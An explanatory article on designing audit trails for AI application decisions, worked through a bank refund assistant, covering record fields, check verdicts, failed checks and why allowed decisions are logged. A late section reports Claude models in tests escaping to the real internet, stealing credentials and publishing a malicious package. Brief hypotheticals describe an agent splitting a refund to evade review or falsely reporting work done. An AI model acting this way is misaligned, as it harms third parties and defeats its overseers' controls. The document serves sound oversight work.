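# Audit logs for AI decisions: recording what was allowed as well as what was blocked, and alerting on patterns

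## What is an audit trail of AI decisions?

An audit trail is a set of records that an organisation keeps as evidence, so that someone who was not there can later work out who or what made a decision, on what basis and with what result. Under NIST's *audit trail*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the records must be enough to reconstruct a sequence of events from its beginning to its outcome. NIST's *audit log* defines a looser term, which covers any chronological record of system activities. ATIS's *audit trail*, a telecommunications industry definition, includes both completed and attempted accesses, so it covers what the system allowed as well as what someone only tried.

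AI applications are programs built around an AI model, usually a large language model, which generates text in response to text. The basic unit of an audit trail is the decision, a point at which the application, or a check around it, determines what happens next, such as an answer, a refusal, an approval or a call to other software. An application makes many of these small decisions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists auditability among its principles for autonomous agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps. This principle requires that authorised parties be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions both while it runs and afterwards. TechTarget's *What CISOs need to know about AI audit logs*, written for heads of corporate security, also counts model updates and configuration changes as audit material, and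 an organisation needs those to make sense of an old decision.

### Where an AI application makes decisions

Suppose a bank runs a customer-service assistant, and a customer writes that the bank has charged her the same £35 fee twice and asks for one charge back. The application consists of a model, tools and checks. Tools are pieces of software the model can call, such as one that looks up an account and one that issues refunds. A check is a rule, a classifier (a model that sorts text into categories) or another language model that evaluates an input, an output or an action, before or after it takes effect. Vendors often call checks guardrails.

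To issue a refund, the model produces text that names a tool and the values to pass to it, and the software around the model determines whether that text results in a payment. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) calls this software the harness. It manages the credentials, passes on the tool calls, runs the checks and keeps the records, so most of what an auditor would want to see comes from the harness.

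The refund request passes through these points on its way:

1. A check reads the customer's message and either lets it through to the model or stops it.
2. The model forms a plan: look up the charges, compare them, refund one if they match.
3. The application fetches the account history and the refund policy. A check can limit what the model gets to see.
4. The model picks the refund tool, and a check can ask whether this assistant may use it for this customer at all.
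5. The model fills in the account and the amount. An assistant may have permission to issue refunds and still have no permission to issue this one.
6. The refund goes through. Up to here the bank can stop it at no cost, and afterwards somebody has to reverse a payment.
7. The refund tool returns a response, which a check can inspect before the model reads it.
8. A check reads the model's reply before the customer does.

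Points 2 to 7 follow Tallam's *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), which lists seven such points in an agent's loop, the last being the sealing of the record itself. Tallam focuses on actions and does not separately list the customer's message or the final reply, which are what the big commercial filters check. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes classifiers that run on both the prompt and the model's completion. The screening service in Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* likewise intercepts prompts before they reach the model and responses before they reach the application.

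One complaint about £35 can therefore involve eight decisions, so a bank will get a much larger number if it counts decisions rather than conversations.

### What a check can conclude

The result of a check is its verdict. There are five.

| Verdict | What happens to the £35 refund |
|---|---|
| Allowed | It goes ahead as the model proposed it |
| Blocked | It does not happen |
| Altered | It goes ahead in a changed form, for example with a smaller amount |
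| Sent to a person | It waits until a member of staff accepts or rejects it |
| Not evaluated | The check failed or nobody ran it, and the refund may or may not have gone ahead |

A flag marks a decision that a check has identified as suspect. Some checks block every decision they flag, while others let flagged decisions through. Google Cloud lets its customers choose either setting.

Working systems use different sets of verdicts. *AgentWall* (2026) describes a safety layer for agents that run on a user's own machine, with three verdicts: allow, deny and ask. Its log captured all 50 decisions in a benchmark session, including the allowed ones. In the one test that failed, a deny rule matched a case that an ask rule should have caught, because the two file paths began with the same characters. A count of stopped actions would not reveal that mistake, since neither rule would have let the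 action run freely. Tallam goes beyond allow and deny with six kinds of intervention, including narrowing an agent's permissions for one step and rolling back an action that has already happened. These fit the five verdicts reasonably well. Narrowing is a form of altering, a pause or deferral ends in some other verdict, and a rollback is a new decision about an earlier action.

LiteLLM's *StandardLoggingPayload Specification* comes closest to a complete list of outcomes. It documents the records of a gateway, a program through which applications send their requests to models. Each check gets one of five statuses: passed, flagged but let through, intervened, failed to respond, and not run. "Intervened" does not distinguish blocking from altering, and there is no status for a decision that is waiting on a person. But the last two statuses record that a check gave no judgement, which many systems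 have no good way to record.

### "Not evaluated" and why systems miscount it

Checks can fail. If Microsoft's filter is down or cannot finish in time, the request completes without filtering, and the application receives HTTP status 200, the ordinary code for success. The developer can tell what happened only by looking for an error message in a specific field of the response. In Microsoft's example of an ordinary pass, the response contains no moderation details, so a developer who looks only for blocks will count the unfiltered reply as approved by the filter.

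Google Cloud's integration similarly skips the screening and carries on with the request if the screening service does not exist in the region, is temporarily unreachable or hits an internal error. Google Cloud presents this as a choice in favour of availability, and for a shop's product assistant it may well be the right one. But *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor*, a guide from Promptfoo, a company that makes testing tools, points out that a reply with no block signal does not prove that any screening took place, and advises developers to track skipped checks separately from clean ones. Google Cloud's reference for its screening interface describes two fields that make this possible, one for whether all, some or none of the filters ran and another for whether they found anything.

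Engineers say that a check "fails open" if it lets requests through when it breaks, and "fails closed" if it blocks them. A check that fails closed inflates the count of blocked requests instead of allowed ones. In *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026), AI reviewers judged 160 requests, half of them authorised and half forbidden. Within each scenario, the operation stayed the same and only the evidence of permission changed. One set-up required the reviewer to write its findings in a fixed structure. When the reviewer was a small model, the software could not read 117 to 124 of the 160 answers, and it blocked every one of those requests.

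In one run, the small model let through none of the 80 forbidden requests, which looks excellent if you count only harm prevented. But it correctly denied only 22 of them, and nobody could parse its answers to the other 58. It also let through only 10 of the 80 authorised requests. When Jing and colleagues forced its output into a readable format, that number rose to 71, and the model still let through no forbidden requests. The format made the model's judgements visible but did not make them reliable. In further runs with the same format, the model approved up to six forbidden requests.

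"Not evaluated" therefore means only that the check did not evaluate the refund. The trail also needs to record whether the refund went ahead.

A list of verdicts won't reveal a worse problem, which is a check that runs without examining the content. The release notes for LiteLLM's *v1.91.3* describe a fix for a fault on one of the gateway's routes, where the text checks had been scanning an empty payload instead of the text from users and tools. Presumably the checks reported a pass, so a log would show allowed decisions even though no check had examined that text.

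### Logs, metrics and traces

An audit trail serves a different purpose from the records most software already produces. Engineers work mainly with three kinds of these records. The *Observability primer* from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises such data, describes their purpose as helping to answer the question "Why is this happening?" An auditor asks something closer to "Who allowed this, and under which rule?" The refund example illustrates the difference.

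OpenTelemetry's *Logs* defines a log as a timestamped text record, often with detailed diagnostic information. A debugging log for the refund might contain the line "14:02:07, refund service timed out, retry 2 of 3". That line would help an engineer on call, but it does not show who asked for the refund or what permitted it.

A metric is a value measured over time, such as the number of refunds per minute. If it jumps from 4 to 40, somebody should look into it, but the metric doesn't record the individual refunds.

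A trace shows the path of one request through the system. Pydantic, which sells monitoring software, defines it as a tree of spans, where a span is a single operation with a name, a start time and a duration. The trace of the refund might show that the whole request took 3.2 seconds, 2.1 of them in the refund service.

The audit trail would show that at 14:02:09 the assistant, acting for this customer, asked to refund £35 to this account. It would also show that a check allowed the request under version 12 of the refund policy, and that the payment went through.

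Tallam distinguishes audit records from ordinary logs by what they guarantee. The programmer who writes each part of the code decides what to log and in what form, so nothing ensures that the log is complete. Audit records share one structure, exist for every decision, and are tamper-evident, meaning that a reader can detect a later change or removal. Tallam concludes that a log stream with a compliance label on it is not an audit trail. This standard is demanding and comes from a proposed architecture, so many records that companies call audit trails would fail it. An audit trail does not require a special file format, and AgentWall keeps its trail in an ordinary text file.

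*Agent-Native Applications* (2026) proposes building agent traces from audit records, so that an investigator can reconstruct a decision path rather than a request path. A decision path may link the prompt, the retrieved documents, the tool calls and the policy decisions that led to an action. With it, an investigator could see which document led the model to decide that a refund was due, whereas an ordinary trace would show that the refund service responded slowly.

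### Who reads an audit trail

After something has gone wrong, an investigator wants to know what the assistant did, in what order, and which other customers it affected. An engineer wants to know why the check reached its verdict in a particular case and whether the next version would reach the same one.

The regulator is asking whether the bank kept to its own rules and to the law throughout March, not just in one case. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) says that answering a question like this requires somebody to specify the policy and its version, the actions and dates covered, the records required and who can supply them, and the rule for deciding. "Our agent is safe" fails because it specifies none of these, while "Every refund above £100 in March had a member of staff's approval" is specific enough to pass if the records support it. If a necessary record is missing, the result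 is "undecidable", and the audit identifies what is missing. The bank cannot use the agent's settings in place of that record, because they show only what the agent could have done.

The customer whose refund the bank refused wants to know who or what refused it, and how to get it put right. Shi and DiFranzo argue that she may need only the action that involved her, the authority claimed for it, the organisation responsible and a route to correction. A developer needs the whole trajectory, the ordered series of steps that the agent took, but giving that to a customer could expose other people's data. Shi and DiFranzo suggest separate views for different readers, all tied to the same identifier and source record.

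Designers also seem to think less about the customer than about any other reader of the audit trail. Shi and DiFranzo reviewed 63 public documents on agent systems, most of them research papers, and found monitoring traces clearly visible in 37 and a way for an affected person to contest an action clearly visible in one. The count is a fair indication of what people who write about agents choose to describe, but it doesn't measure how many systems offer a remedy, because the study chose documents rich in technical detail and could not see controls that companies keep private.

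### The bank assistant in numbers

Suppose the bank's assistant makes 100,000 checked decisions a day, and 10 of them are harmful, such as refunding a fraudster or disclosing one customer's balance to another. The base rate, which is the share of decisions that are harmful before any check is applied, is then 0.01%. For simplicity, the check always runs and blocks everything it flags. It catches 95% of the harmful decisions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

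An average day then looks like this:

| | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful (10) | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| Harmless (99,990) | about 1,000 | about 98,990 |

A harmless decision that the check flags is a false positive, and a harmful decision that it allows is a miss, or false negative. The assistant averages half a miss a day, or one every two days.

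## What should each record contain?

The fields in an audit record should let people answer questions such as who allowed a refund or whether the money moved. No agreed list of fields exists. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (2026) surveyed published formats for logging decisions and found that each addressed one concern, such as authorising agents, complying with clinical rules or tracking where data came from. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* names two draft standards for AI logs, neither of which was complete when the article appeared.

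### A full record of one refund

This is what a full record of the £35 refund could look like, with invented values.

| Group | Field | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Customer | C-20718, signed in to her own account |
| | Agent | Customer-service assistant, agent 3 |
| | Authority | Her request in message M-1; section 4 of the refund policy |
| Time and order | Requested | 12 March 2026, 14:02:09 UTC |
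| | Position | Step 6 of the task |
| What the model saw | Message | M-1, stored copy |
| | Retrieved document | Refund policy, version 12, section 4 |
| | Tool result | Account history: £35 fee on 3 March, £35 fee on 4 March |
| Versions | Model | Model name requested; exact version that answered |
| | Prompt and agent | Prompt 31, agent release 5.2 |
| | Policy and check | Refund policy 12, permission check 2.4 |
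| Check | Verdict | Allowed |
| | Deciding rule | R-7, duplicate fees up to £100 |
| | Risk score and threshold | 0.18; the check flags at 0.60 or above |
| Action | Tool call | Refund £35.00 to account ending 4402 |
| Effect | Response from refund service | Success |
| | Ledger | £35.00 credited at 14:02:11, entry L-88213 |
| Human review | Review | Not required up to £100; none took place |
| | Override | None |
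| Joining identifiers | Conversation, task, tool call | V-5519, T-1, K-6 |

The application can't write the whole record at once, because the effect comes two seconds after the verdict. *TRACE* (2026), a proposed record format, prohibits any lasting change without a record that carries a verdict. Under this rule, the application stores everything down to the tool call before any money moves, and adds the effect afterwards. If the application crashes in between, the missing effect shows an investigator which record to look into.

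### Who acted, and on whose authority

The customer asked for the refund, the assistant made it, and the permission came from the refund policy. The record needs separate fields for the requester, the actor and the authority because these can vary independently. If the customer's husband had asked from his own login for the money to go to her account, the tool call would look the same. Without the authority field, the bank can still establish who did what, but not whether they were entitled to do it.

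An entry that reads "authorised: yes" is a poor record of a customer's approval, because it is often unclear whether she gave it. When an assistant asks her something before changing her account, her reply may supply a value, pick an option or authorise the change, and often nothing in the trace distinguishes these. If the assistant asks which charge she means and she writes "the second one", she has picked a charge, but whether she has also approved a refund is open to interpretation. *Canonical Procedural Actions* (2026) describes a method for labelling the steps in agent traces that gives all such exchanges one label, with a warning that the label cannot establish explicit authorisation. A bank that needs explicit approval therefore has to ask for it in a separate step and store the answer.

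Letting ordinary software check authority may also be better than relying on the model. *Correct Is Not Governed* (2026) describes a layer of fixed rules around AI agents. In its tests, a rule forced a refusal in cases where a required kind of authority was missing and the model never refused by itself. Software can apply a rule like that only if authority is a field it can read.

### When, and in what order

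Clocks on different machines differ slightly, so each record includes a step number as well as a time. The step number matters most when a refund needs approval, because it shows whether a member of staff approved the payment before or after the money was sent.

### What the model saw

Suppose the account-history tool mistakenly lists a single £35 charge twice. The model reads two charges, applies the policy correctly and refunds a fee that the bank was entitled to keep. If the record doesn't include the tool's result, this looks like a mistake by the model, and the engineers may spend a week rewriting the prompt instead of repairing the tool.

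OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, a set of standard field names for AI applications, recommends recording at least an identifier and a relevance score for each retrieved document. The record also needs the document's version or a copy, because the text may change or become unavailable after the decision.

Copies of instructions, inputs and outputs take up space and often contain personal data, and OpenTelemetry leaves them out by default. For live systems with sensitive data or large volumes, it recommends storing the content elsewhere, under separate access controls, and putting a reference in the trace. Its documentation still lists a common format for these references as future work, so each company has to create its own.

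*Traccia* (2026), a governance platform built on OpenTelemetry, adds a cryptographic hash of each input and output. The hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the text changes, so it can confirm that a stored copy matches the original. Nobody can recover the text from a hash, so a bank that kept only hashes would never find the fault in the account-history tool.

### Versions, scores and thresholds

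Each record should identify the exact model release that made the decision. An engineer needs this to work out whether today's assistant would make the same refund. The model name in the application's settings may not be enough, because a provider can answer a request for a general name with a particular release. OpenTelemetry therefore has separate fields for the model requested and the model that answered, such as "gpt-4" and "gpt-4-0613". *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a system that looks for gaps in compliance with the EU's AI Act, counts a log without usable version information as a gap because nobody can reproduce the decision from it.

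The risk score of 0.18 means little without the threshold. The check flags refunds at 0.60, so this one passed comfortably, but with a threshold of 0.20 it would only just have passed. *TRACE* has a policy version field that identifies all the conditions, weights and thresholds behind a verdict, which works as long as the bank keeps every old version of the policy. Copying the threshold into the record takes only a few bytes and means reviewers don't have to look it up.

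The deciding rule explains a verdict in a way the score can't. Kube Agentic Networking's *0033 Observability*, a proposal for software that connects agents to tools, would record the rule that decided the outcome and whether it allowed or denied the action. It would also mark verdicts that came from a built-in fallback because no explicit rule applied. When AgentWall mixed up a deny rule and an ask rule, the rule's name would have made the mistake easy to find. But if a record can only say "allow" or "deny", an altered refund would look like an ordinary approval.

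### What the application did, and what happened

The tool call is a request for a payment. "Success" is the refund service's report of what it did, and the ledger entry is evidence from a different system that the money arrived. *Correct Is Not Governed* asks for such independent evidence because an agent can report that a task is complete when it isn't. A payment can also go through without being reported. If a refund request times out after the payment has gone through and the application tries again, the customer is paid twice and gets £70. From the tool calls alone, the bank sees one failed attempt and one successful one, and can't tell how much it paid.

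Records also tend to hold less than their designers wanted. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) presents a reusable design for an agent's audit trail, meant to capture why the agent acted as well as what it did. The sample code records the time, the session, the function's name and whether it was about to run. For a failure, it records the function's name and the error but leaves the time and session at their default values. The code is an illustration, and a real system would presumably add to it. Anyone who used it unchanged could tell that a refund function ran, but not the amount, the account or the reason.

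### Whether a person stepped in

The entry for the £35 refund reads "not required", which is better than a blank. A blank could mean that the policy required no review, that the review never happened or that the software failed to record it.

When someone reviews a decision, the record needs to include the reviewer's identity, the time, what the reviewer approved and the result. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) quotes a requirement from OWASP, a software security organisation, that lists the same items for important actions an AI system takes on its own initiative. The reviewer's identity can be hard to get. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company that installed Langfuse, an open-source tool for tracing AI applications, partly to meet the AI Act's logging rules. Its developers could then trace errors that customers reported, but the logs identified the customer organisation and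 not the person in it who had checked a result. Fixing this would have required changing the login system as well as the logs, and might have conflicted with data privacy.

The record of an override needs to show what the member of staff did, not just that an override happened. They might have ignored the assistant's suggestion, replaced it with a different amount or reversed a refund that had already gone through, and only a reversal leaves a payment to recover.

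### Identifiers that join the records

One complaint about a fee produces up to eight records, and if the assistant hands the payment to a second agent, some of them will be in another system. The second agent's record shows an instruction from the first. To trace that instruction back to the customer's message, an investigator needs an identifier that both agents stored.

*Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) uses the term "decision diffusion" for the problem that arises when several agents each settle part of a decision and no single log contains all of it. The paper sketches a protocol for linking these logs but leaves its formal specification to later work. The full text of the 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) gives the job of keeping the audit trail coherent to whoever runs the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates the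 agents.

Identifiers can become inconsistent even within one product. *Standardize thread/caller correlation on AI OTel spans (map tags to gen_ai.conversation.id)*, a request to the developers of the website system Drupal, reports that Drupal's AI records use undocumented tags to group related calls, so every program that displays the records has to work out the grouping for itself. One update introduced a new tag that no existing program could read. The request proposes using OpenTelemetry's standard conversation identifier instead.

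### How three published lists compare

AU-3 is a control in NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls. Open Security Architecture's *AU-03 Content of Audit Records* reproduces its requirement that a record establish what type of event occurred, when and where it occurred, its source, its outcome, and the identity of the people or things involved. Tarleton State University's *AU-3* lists the same six items and marks them as part of NIST's low baseline, so they are a minimum for ordinary computer systems. A record of the refund could satisfy all six with "refund, 14:02:09, refund service, assistant, success, C-20718" and still omit the evidence, the policy and the model's version.

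The Singapore Consensus (Bengio and colleagues) asks developers to record much more about the agent's work: inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning traces. It also calls for an interface where users can see what the agent did for them. The list does not mention the reviewer or the policy version, though the document treats identity and human oversight as separate principles.

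OpenTelemetry is the only one of the three that gives exact field names, and those are still changing. OpenTelemetry's *Moved* announces that the AI conventions now have their own repository. The move happened in June, and the new repository had no official release by 21 August, according to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), an article on the site of a company that sells a gateway. The comparison below uses the fields from before the move, except for the evaluation event, which follows Wang's description.

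| Question | AU-3 | Bengio and colleagues | OpenTelemetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acted? | Yes | Under a separate principle | Agent's identifier and name |
| On whose authority? | No separate item | No separate item | No field for it |
| What did the model see? | No | Yes | Optional, off by default |
| Which versions? | No | Not listed | Model and agent |
| What did the check conclude? | Outcome of the event only | Outcomes in general | An event for evaluation scores and explanations |
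| What did the agent do? | Type of event | Tool calls and parameters | Tool's name; parameters and results optional |
| Who reviewed it? | Only as a person involved | Under a separate principle | No field for it |
| What joins the records? | No | Coherent trails across agents | Conversation and tool-call identifiers |

The default settings leave out the optional fields, so a trace of the refund would contain neither the £35 nor the account. The bank has to change those settings if it wants to use its traces as an audit trail. None of the lists has a separate field for the authority behind an action, which a regulator or an aggrieved customer is likely to ask about first.

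### Do system logs miss the human side?

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls, versions and errors are not enough for high-risk work that people and AI systems do together. Many serious failures, on this view, come from confusion over roles, bad delegation, or oversight that exists only on paper, and a log of system events can look perfectly normal throughout. The paper proposes six additions:

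- moments when authority passes between the system and a person;
- the role the system is supposed to have, next to the role it has in practice;
- points at which a person exercises oversight;
- episodes in which somebody notices a misunderstanding and corrects it;
- grounding signals, which probably means signs that both sides understand the same thing;
- who owns the final decision.

The evidence for this is an invented hiring process and one real dispute, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for its chatbot's wrong advice about refunds. These examples make the gap plausible but don't establish how often it causes harm. The legal basis is also disputed. The ICML paper interprets Article 12 of the AI Act, on record-keeping, as requiring its additions. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) accepts that a bare log may satisfy part of that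 article, and bases its own argument on Article 14, on human oversight. A log can meet the recording duty without providing any evidence that someone was able to oversee the system.

Suppose a customer asks the bank for a £140 refund, claiming a duplicate charge. Because the sum is above £100, the check sends the request to a member of staff. The account history shows only one charge, so the refund should not go ahead. The case opens on the reviewer's screen at 16:40:03, and she approves it at 16:40:05 without opening the account history.

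An ordinary record would contain her name, the time, the amount, the account and the word "approved". That covers every item in the OWASP requirement and looks like good oversight. *Traccia* would add any comment she left, and it describes linking an automated decision to the person who approved it as putting the AI Act's oversight requirement into practice. The record of this refund would contain that link even though nobody had overseen the decision.

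The ICML paper is right that something is missing, but its additions would help only if the bank filled them in with observations. An entry that an oversight point "took place" only repeats the approval. The useful facts are when the case opened, what the screen displayed, which evidence the reviewer opened and what she changed. With those, an investigator can see that she had two seconds to review the case and never opened the account history from that screen.

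Even then the record does not prove that she approved blindly. She might have looked at the account in another system a minute earlier. Nor does an open document prove that someone read it. A reviewer who kept the history open for 40 seconds might have been doing something else, and staff who learn that the bank counts opened documents will open them. The screen may also be at fault, for example if it displayed "duplicate charge confirmed" in large letters above the approve button. That is a good reason to store what the reviewer saw as well as what she did, since otherwise people will tend to blame her.

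### Should the record include the model's reasoning?

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. For the £35 refund, a model might write: "The customer paid the same fee on 3 and 4 March. Policy allows refunds of duplicate fees up to £100. I will refund one." Bengio and colleagues want this reasoning logged, including the plans a model rejected and the influence of retrieved documents on its decisions. They also describe Google's approach, which records intermediate reasoning steps only where feasible. Recording these steps is difficult partly because, as Wang points out, standard telemetry cannot expose reasoning hidden inside the model, so the application can store only what the provider returns.

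The stored passage proves only that the model produced this text before it called the refund tool. The text is another output of the same model, and the way a model generates text doesn't guarantee that the reasons it gives are the ones the action depended on. Perhaps the customer also threatened to close her account, and the assistant would have paid anyone who did that. The passage about duplicate fees could then be accurate in every detail and still omit the reason for the refund.

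Rerunning the decision is a better test. The bank takes the stored inputs, removes the second charge from the account history and runs the same versions of the model and prompt in a copy of the system that can't move money. It then puts the charge back and removes the threat. Because a model's answers vary, the bank runs each variant many times. If the assistant refunds the fee in 20 runs out of 20 with the second charge and in 19 out of 20 without it, the duplicate charge had little to do with the refund, whatever the reasoning contained. *Correct Is Not Governed* describes a similar comparison, between the actual run and one with a governing fact changed, as something its system could eventually do.

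To run the test, the bank needs a record of the inputs, the versions and settings such as the temperature, which controls how much the model's answers vary. OpenTelemetry also has a field for the seed, a number that makes a repeated request more likely, but not certain, to return the same result. The bank can't run the test if the provider has withdrawn the model. A successful test shows how the model behaves in cases like this one, but doesn't fully explain why it acted as it did at 14:02:09 on 12 March.

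The model's reasoning is still worth keeping for actions that move money or change an account. It gives an investigator somewhere to start, and it can be checked against the other fields. If the reasoning mentions staff approval but the record contains no review, either the record of the review was lost or the model invented the approval. If the model writes that it will split a £140 refund into two £70 payments to avoid review, the bank has a strong reason to investigate, but the absence of such a passage is only weak reassurance.

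The bank should therefore label the passage as text from the model and keep it separate from the deciding rule, the reason the check allowed the refund. If staff request an explanation the next day, it belongs in a separate record with its own timestamp. The model writes that explanation after the fact and may give a plausible justification for a refund that had no good reason behind it.

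## Why record the decisions that were allowed?

On an average day, the bank's check blocks about 1,000 decisions and allows about 99,000. Logging only the blocked ones would take roughly a hundredth of the space needed to log them all, and would store far less data about customers who did nothing unusual. It would also seem to capture every decision worth examining.

There are five reasons to record the 99,000 allowed decisions as well. These records include any harm that the check missed, and they supply the totals needed to calculate rates. The bank also needs them to find out whether the check treats customers unequally, to reconstruct how someone caused harm through a series of permitted steps, and to test a new rule on past traffic. Some of these reasons are stronger than others, and some justify only a very short record.

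### Misses are found only among allowed decisions

Suppose the bank logs only blocks, and staff review every one. On an average day they find that 9.5 of about 1,009 blocked decisions were harmful. The check's precision, meaning the share of blocks that were right, is therefore about 0.9%. It turns away about 105 harmless requests for each harmful one it stops.

The share of harm that the check caught is called recall, and no amount of work on the log of blocks will produce it. Recall in the example is 95%, but to calculate that you have to know that there were 10 harmful decisions in total. If there had been 100 and the check had caught the same 9.5, the log would look practically identical:

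| | 10 harmful decisions | 100 harmful decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful decisions blocked | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Harmless decisions blocked | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| Precision | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Harmful decisions allowed | 0.5 | 90.5 |
| Recall | 95% | 9.5% |

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report the "accuracy" of their automated moderation but doesn't define the word. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, argue that it should mean precision and recall. Literal accuracy, the share of all decisions a check gets right, is close to useless when harm is rare. The bank's check has an accuracy of 99.0%. If the bank switched it off, accuracy would rise to 99.99%, because only the 10 harmful decisions would be wrong.

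The bank can't rely on complaints to find its misses. A customer may complain if she finds out that the assistant disclosed her balance to a stranger, but a fraudster who received a refund won't. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing platform Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. Across its policies, that share correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports.

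### Rates and comparisons need both kinds of record

If the number of blocks doubles from 1,000 to 2,000, an attack may be under way, the assistant may be twice as busy, or somebody may have made the check stricter. The number of blocks alone doesn't show which. Wei and colleagues make the same complaint about platforms that publish only the number of posts they acted against.

Dividing blocks by total decisions would rule out the busy day as an explanation. But the bank can get that total from a counter, storing one number a day instead of 99,000 records, so the need for a denominator is a weaker reason to record allowed decisions than it first appears. A stronger reason is that someone has to decide in advance what a counter will count. If an engineer wants to compare the block rate for refunds under prompt 30 and prompt 31, a single daily total won't help. A short record of each allowed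 decision, with the time, tool, versions and verdict, lets her do the count afterwards. Pinterest gets a similar benefit from its daily sample, because it stores enough about each item to break the results down by country or age of content without drawing a new sample.

A log of blocks alone can hide unequal treatment, because calculating block rates also requires the number of requests that were allowed. Suppose that in one month a bank's check blocks 400 of 40,000 refund requests in English and 100 of 2,000 in Polish. The block rates are 1% and 5%, which should worry the bank, but the log of blocks alone would suggest that English speakers were treated worse.

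The bank still shouldn't conclude that the check is unfair, since the Polish requests might more often have fallen outside the policy. A better test is to take only refund requests for duplicate fees under £100 where the account history shows both charges, and see whether the check blocked a larger share of the Polish ones. The bank can only do this if it has the evidence behind the allowed requests as well as their verdicts. US mortgage lenders report the applications they approve as well as those they deny, partly so that regulators can make such comparisons. The bank may not be able to compare every group, because it often has no record of a customer's ethnicity or disability.

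### A harmful sequence may consist of allowed steps

Someone who has taken over a customer's account asks the assistant to change the phone number. The next day he resets the password, then raises the transfer limit and moves £4,000. Customers do all of these things for good reasons, so a check that judges one request at a time allows all four. A log that records only blocked requests has no entry for the theft. Someone who makes small requests to find out where the check starts to flag them will also produce mostly allowed decisions.

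A record of allowed decisions is very useful for investigating a theft afterwards. It is less useful for preventing one, because someone has to be looking for the sequence of allowed actions as it happens, and most customers who change a phone number and reset a password have just bought a new phone.

It also affects how the bank can save space. If the bank keeps a random tenth of allowed decisions, the chance of keeping all four steps is 1 in 10,000. If it picks a random tenth of customers and keeps everything they did, the chance is 1 in 10.

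### Anthropic's search of its stored test runs

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the most detailed public example of allowed actions that turned out to matter. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Later that month, its competitor Anthropic searched for evidence that its own Claude models had done anything similar.

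The company had kept transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests. It began searching them on Thursday 23 July and stopped all its cyber evaluations that day, after finding transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which internet access had been possible. By the next day it had identified three incidents involving six runs. The earliest dated from April.

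All six runs were exercises in which Claude had to break into a machine and find a hidden piece of text. According to the prompt, Claude had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misconfiguration in an environment run by Irregular, an outside testing firm.

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data.
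- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company. Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

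Anthropic notified Irregular and tried to contact the three organisations on 27 July. The two it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

The models ran without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic puts on its public products, so no check could block anything and a log of blocks would have been empty. Strictly speaking, the actions weren't allowed either, because nothing evaluated them. The case supports recording every decision, whatever its verdict.

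It also shows that a small random sample is likely to miss rare harm. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so a random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including any of them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published at the end of August 2026, says the company had generally run automated reviews of evaluations only after the fact, and only on a sample of transcripts.

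We can infer very little about ordinary use from the figure of one in 23,500, because in these tests Anthropic had told the model to attack something and had deliberately removed the usual safeguards. The transcripts from April were also of no use to anyone until July. As Lowenstein Sandler, a US law firm, writes, "Logs no one queries are archaeology." The firm also points out that the party that caused the harm held the main evidence of it, and looked at that evidence only after an unrelated event. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing*, quotes a security researcher, Charlie Eriksen, who was encouraged by the review but concerned that the tests seemed to lack real-time monitoring. Anthropic's account lists such monitoring among the measures that could have revealed the problem sooner.

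In September, Anthropic disclosed that the July search had also been incomplete, because the AI agents it relied on had missed a set of transcripts of runs with internet access. The company came across them in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. The transcripts included a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into a third party's systems, bringing the total to seven runs in four incidents.

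Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and flagged 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those, and the search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure, because the models wrote that they were in a simulation. After rerunning parts of the stored transcripts with altered evidence, it decided that the models' reasoning had been biased towards concluding they were in a simulation. It could correct both mistakes only because it still had the transcripts.

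### How many misses are there?

Searching every record is the best method if the harm leaves a trace that software can find. The bank can search all allowed refunds for cases where the account history contains only one charge. But a person has to read a conversation to judge whether an assistant gave a customer subtly wrong advice about a loan, and nobody can read 99,000 conversations a day.

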